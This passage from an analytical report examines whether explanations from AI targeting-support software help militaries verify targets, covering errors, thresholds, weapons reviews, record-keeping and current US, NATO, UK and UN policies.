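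Wood offers the alternative of a military dog handler, who can't read the dog's mind but knows, after long training together, when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but a description such as "faster and more frantic" wouldn't help a stranger who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than Wood can but predict Buddy's behavior less well. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that people can reasonably trust an opaque system if it works across many test conditions and holds back when the target is unclear. A system that gives wrong explanations may deserve less trust than one that gives none.

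He considers explainable AI valuable for engineers who design systems and find faults, and he accepts that it may help users in some cases. The experiments with people mostly support his view, since explanations reliably helped users only when the users had something to check the explanations against.

The comparison with dogs is less convincing. Handlers learn from feedback, because the dog either finds the food or doesn't. Operators often get no feedback after a strike, so months of practice could make them more confident without making them better at spotting errors. An update can also change a classifier overnight, while a dog's ability to find explosives generally stays the same from one day to the next. And a classifier that relies on a shortcut may behave predictably for a year, until the unit moves to a new town, where the operator's experience would lead them to trust it when they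 shouldn't.

Predictability therefore has to come mostly from testing, and testing has limits of its own. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence

true error rate < about 3 / n

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 1%. They would need 3,000 trials without an error to conclude that it is probably below 0.1%. Either result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Explanations can help testers decide which other conditions to try, and Wood recommends using them for this.

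Wood's main historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner. He blames poor teamwork and quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues use the same incident as a case of a crew rejecting a system that was right. The two accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little, but neither attributes the shootdown to a hidden algorithm. The example supports Wood's claim that an explainable system wouldn't have been enough, but it is weaker evidence of what would have been.

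### Human reasons

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer for the American Red Cross and reserve army officer, uses evidence from psychology to dispute a common assumption among critics of opaque software, that a human decision-maker could explain the same decision. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, none mentioned the word pair, and they gave reasons like "I like the Tide box". In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes left them with the wrong picture. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

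Kovite gives two examples from Afghanistan. In 2011, insurgents had attacked a group of American soldiers every day for a week when the soldiers thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one with a weapon slung on his back. The commander called in an air attack. The people were actually girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. In 2015, the crew of an American gunship asked whether the people outside a building in Kunduz might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. The building was a Doctors Without Borders hospital, and the attack killed about 40 people.

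Kovite concludes that explainable AI could be easier to correct than people are. She expected one bad week to sway a well-designed algorithm less than it swayed the soldiers. That was a reasonable hope in 2019, but researchers have since found that language models, like the students, leave real influences out of their stated reasons. An algorithm could also learn the soldiers' mistake if people like them had labelled its training images.

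Her evidence better supports a different conclusion. If people are this bad at reporting their own reasoning, the law can't sensibly depend on a commander's doing so accurately. The legal test is mostly whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the same decision. An investigator can check the video for a weapon without knowing why a soldier thought there was one. The same approach works for software, so the saved video, the sources and the test results matter more than a description of the network's reasoning.

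Asking people for a reason is still worthwhile, even if the reason is unreliable, because reviewers can find faults in it. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the answer the gunship crew received was circular, whereas "target confirmed" would have contained no reasoning to criticize.

### "Everything feasible" when the advice comes from software

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target predates this kind of software. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) works out what that duty requires when militaries use such systems. It uses the press reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate.

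Wolf divides the process into stages. Someone decides which group of people may lawfully be attacked, and someone chooses a method of recognising its members and the features to look for. The software and an operator then classify each person, and finally the army has to find the person it means to attack. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty covers all of them. Otherwise a commander could meet the duty by carefully establishing that a factory was military, then order pilots to bomb from too high to tell it from the civilian factory nearby. The errors also accumulate. If the classification is right 90% of the time and the location is right in 90% of those cases, the army attacks the right person for the right reason only 81% of the time. An explanation of why the software flagged a man doesn't show whether the army has found him, because someone else may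 be carrying his phone.

Some features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, make a person a lawful target. Wolf calls other features proxies because they only correlate with membership in such a group. The proxies reportedly used in Gaza included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, none of which makes a person a lawful target. A perfectly faithful explanation of a system that relies on proxies would list them, but that list would not give a commander a reason to kill someone. The commander needs to know how often people with that combination of features turn out to be fighters. Wolf therefore treats measuring the false positive rate as the first precaution.

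The term "false-positive rate" can mislead because it has two meanings. Wolf uses it for the share of flagged people who are not targets, while statisticians usually mean the share of non-targets who get flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the rate was 73% by Wolf's definition and 5% by the usual one. A commander who hears "a false-positive rate of 5%" needs to ask which definition it uses.

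"Feasible" generally means practicable or practically possible, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. Wolf reads this as a comparison, in which a precaution is required if the harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose a slower method of classification halves the errors. If 200 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, it prevents 100 mistakes, but if ten are wrong, it prevents five. The same delay could be required in the first case and optional in the second, so an army can't make the comparison without measuring its errors. Even with those measurements, two careful lawyers might disagree about either case, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against hours of delay.

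Choosing the threshold score at which the software flags someone is part of the same duty. Wolf imagines a profile that is right about 99% of the people who fully match it, but only half of the real targets fully match it. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also flags more civilians. The lower row of the table below uses invented results for a group of 1,000 fighters.

| | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
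|---|---|---|---|
| Full match required | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| Lower threshold | 800 | 89 | 90% |
| Added by lowering it | 300 | 84 | 78% |

The new overall figure is 90%, but more than one in five of the added flags is wrong. No explanation of a single flag would reveal that error rate. The officer who sets the threshold may do so weeks before any operator sees a name, and on Wolf's reading, the duty to verify already covers that decision.

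Operators can catch the remaining errors in two ways. They can review the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right, though Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace, in the time available, how the software combined so many features. They can also check information the software did not use. The reported check that a person flagged by Lavender was male is an example, but it is weak. If 95 of every 100 people wrongly flagged are men, it catches only the other five. A recent picture of the man driving an ambulance would be much more useful.

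Wolf's analysis implies that the law contains no separate duty to obtain an explanation. An explanation is one possible precaution, and commanders must use it if it is feasible and reduces mistakes. If heatmaps help operators as they helped the circuit-board inspectors, an army would struggle to justify leaving them out. But heatmaps would be a poor precaution if operators respond like the radiologists, who caught fewer errors with them. An army has to test its own operators to find out whether heatmaps help them.

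It also cannot leave the whole duty to them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to describing these systems as mere aids to human decisions. They argue that the software Israel reportedly used was increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement before anyone was asked to approve a target.

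### Legal reviews and tests before use

According to Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a lawyer who reviews a new weapon must decide whether it is unlawful in every use, for instance because nobody can direct it at a lawful target, and whether particular uses are unlawful. The second question matters more for most AI systems, so a sensible approval comes with conditions, such as "vehicles only, in open country, in daylight".

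Salmanowitz hoped that explanations would help set those conditions. In simulated tests, they could show which cues a weapon prioritised and how it handled unfamiliar situations. Lawyers could then debate whether the weapon was accurate enough rather than whether it was predictable. She also suggested programming a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard would fail if a false explanation met the criteria. She made her argument conditional on the success of DARPA's programme, which was still running when she wrote.

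Test results show a reviewer how often the system was right under the conditions tested, and an explanation may suggest where those results will stop applying. If saliency maps for a vehicle classifier keep highlighting the ground, for example, the classifier may be relying on terrain to identify vehicles. The reviewing lawyer can then withhold approval for new terrain until testers have checked this with edited images.

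Some of the most widely used targeting software may escape legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a government can argue that a program that only recommends targets is none of these. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Governments that accept this would find it hard to justify reviewing a missile but not the software that selects its target.

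Retraining a system that has passed testing can introduce new errors without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier both get 95% of the same 1,000 test images right. Each makes 50 errors, and if the errors don't overlap, the versions disagree on 100 images. The new version's errors could all be misclassified ambulances, and its accuracy would still be 95%. Testers should therefore compare versions image by image, which requires keeping the old model, the test images, the labels and the names of those who assigned them. Some weapons might continue learning in the field. McFarland and Assaad, whose legal research Wood cites, found that this doesn't in itself make a weapon unlawful but makes the necessary review far more stringent.

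Secrecy limits reviewers, and better explanation methods can't fix that. Sullivan distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate concealment, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by a deeper mismatch between how networks and people process information. Explanation methods are aimed mainly at the mismatch. If a supplier withholds its training data, a reviewer can't find the wrong labels in it, however good the explanations are. The reviewer needs a security clearance and a contract that gives access to the data.

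### What to save before anything goes wrong

Auditors examine many routine decisions, and investigators examine one that went badly. Both depend on what the system saved at the time.

| Record | What a reviewer can establish | If nobody saved it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Whether this version passed its tests, and how it responds to altered inputs | A rerun tests a different system |
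| Inputs, with sources and dates | Whether the evidence supported the flag | A bad input looks the same as a bad model |
| Output, with the scores for other categories | What the software recommended, and how narrowly | The reviewer has to rely on memories |
| Explanation as displayed | What the operator could have learned from it | A new explanation may differ from the old one |
| Human action, with times and reasons | Whether anyone checked, asked for more or dismissed a warning | Approval after 20 seconds looks like approval after 20 minutes |

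Saved copies of an image classifier take up little storage. One with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, so an army could keep a new version every week for ten years in 52 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. A language model with a trillion parameters needs about two terabytes per version at two bytes each, and the supplier may run it on its own servers and retire old versions when it likes. In that case, the army has to secure access to old versions in the contract. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 might help. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum stops vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying AI that American forces depend on without prior government approval. The provision is meant to keep systems running, but the approval step would also be a good time to save a copy.

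An army can keep its models secret and still let outsiders check these records. It could give an independent inspector a cryptographic hash of each model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters it. After a strike, the inspector could confirm that the model the army presents is the one it registered, without learning how the model recognises a missile launcher. The inspector would also need a log linking that model to the strike.

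An auditor who finds that an operator approved 498 of 500 recommendations, typically in 20 seconds each, has reason to look further. The recommendations may have been good, so the auditor should have a second team judge a sample of the cases without seeing the software's answers. The auditor can also sort thousands of saved explanations, which might show that 40 flags in one week all depended on the same phone mast. An operator working on one name at a time couldn't see that pattern. The log should also record whether the operator opened each explanation or the sources behind it, because a saved explanation isn't evidence that anyone read it.

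An investigator has to distinguish the explanation on the screen at 18:40, which is evidence of what the operator could have known, from one produced months later with better methods and altered inputs. The later explanation may show why the model was wrong, but it would be unfair to blame a commander for ignoring a heatmap that didn't exist yet. It would be equally wrong to excuse a faulty model because the display looked convincing.

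The *Vincennes* case shows that plain records can reveal a discrepancy without an explanation of the system. Data recorded by the ship's combat system showed the airliner climbing, while several of the crew remembered it descending towards them. Without the recording, the navy's investigators would have had little except the crew's memories, which, as Kovite's examples suggest, can be sincere and wrong.

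Records also help with what Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem". A system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people from design to use, and when software contributes early in the targeting process, it becomes harder to see how a decision to use force came about. In the dusk case, people labelled the training images, set the threshold and approved the system for use in towns, and an analyst and a commander acted on the flag. A heatmap of the 0.9 does not show who any of these people were. Salmanowitz expected explanations given during testing to make responsibility clearer, because it would fall on whoever saw them and chose to delegate the task to the machine. That works only if the test reports this person saw were kept.

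Outsiders usually have none of this material. The Pentagon's review of the Minab strike, for example, has not been released. In June, the Department of War's *DTM 26-001* (2026) set procedures for how the American military communicates publicly about casualties during hostilities. Better casualty figures would help outsiders decide which strikes to ask about, but they can't show what was on an operator's screen.

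### What current policies require

Most official language about explaining military AI is in statements of principle. The legally binding rules concern verifying targets and reviewing weapons, and they don't mention explanations. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains these rules. However, Wolf considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

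US policy is worded more directly than most national policies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and requires a display that trained operators can readily understand. "Relevant personnel" could mean operators, engineers or investigators, who need quite different explanations. The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it, and it covers weapon systems, not every program that suggests a target. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the updated directive kept the requirement for commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

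That wording may not last. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's most recent update, but in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered a new version by 3 September and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and asked for tighter definitions. If the new version drops the word "explainable", it would remove the clearest American commitment to explainability.

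Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the standard for AI in Trump's national security memorandum as reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with commanders at every level personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes this standard to mean testing a system before deployment, monitoring it while it runs and being able to shut it off if it goes wrong. It adds that the standard is only as good as the means of verifying that systems meet it, such as independent evaluation. Breaking Defense quotes the memorandum's promise of rigorous testing but asks what will happen to the Pentagon's main policy on AI safeguards.

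Wood would probably approve of the preference for testing over explanation. But a commander who is personally accountable also needs to see test results for the conditions at hand, and a promise of testing doesn't guarantee that. Another order, in the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), required the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days. The catalogues are meant to open up data for AI, but an auditor could also use them to trace where a target record came from.

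NATO made "Explainability and Traceability" one of its AI principles in 2021, asking that AI be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan notes that NATO's revised strategy reaffirmed the principles but set no goals for explainability, and that the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 omits explainability. The declaration calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, which concern how people built a system, not why it flagged a particular person.

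British policy addresses the operator's problem more directly. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles call for relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems *and their outputs*, and for designers to build ways of achieving that understanding into the systems. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into internal requirements for defence staff.

In 2019, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons adopted guiding principles that keep responsibility with people and call for legal reviews, but do not mention explainability. The group has since worked on elements of a possible agreement and has a mandate to report to a review conference in 2026. The draft elements will be binding only if states adopt them in a treaty. A nonbinding General Assembly resolution of December 2024 on military AI affirms that international law applies to these systems.

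| Text | Wording on understanding or tracing AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | None, but requires feasible verification and weapons reviews | Binding on its parties |
| US directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | "Explainable by relevant personnel" | Binding within the department |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable | Binding on US agencies |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" | Principle |
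| UK principles, 2022 | Relevant people understand systems and outputs | Principle, with internal rules since 2024 |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data and documents "transparent and auditable" | Not legally binding |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | Human responsibility and legal review | Not legally binding |

The NATO and British wording, that a system be "appropriately" understandable, is too vague for a reviewer to test. Reviewers can test more specific questions, such as whether trained operators reject more wrong flags with the explanation than without it, or whether investigators can reproduce last month's output. The principles also don't specify which records an army must keep or for how long, so an army could endorse all of them and still overwrite the model before an investigator asks to see it.
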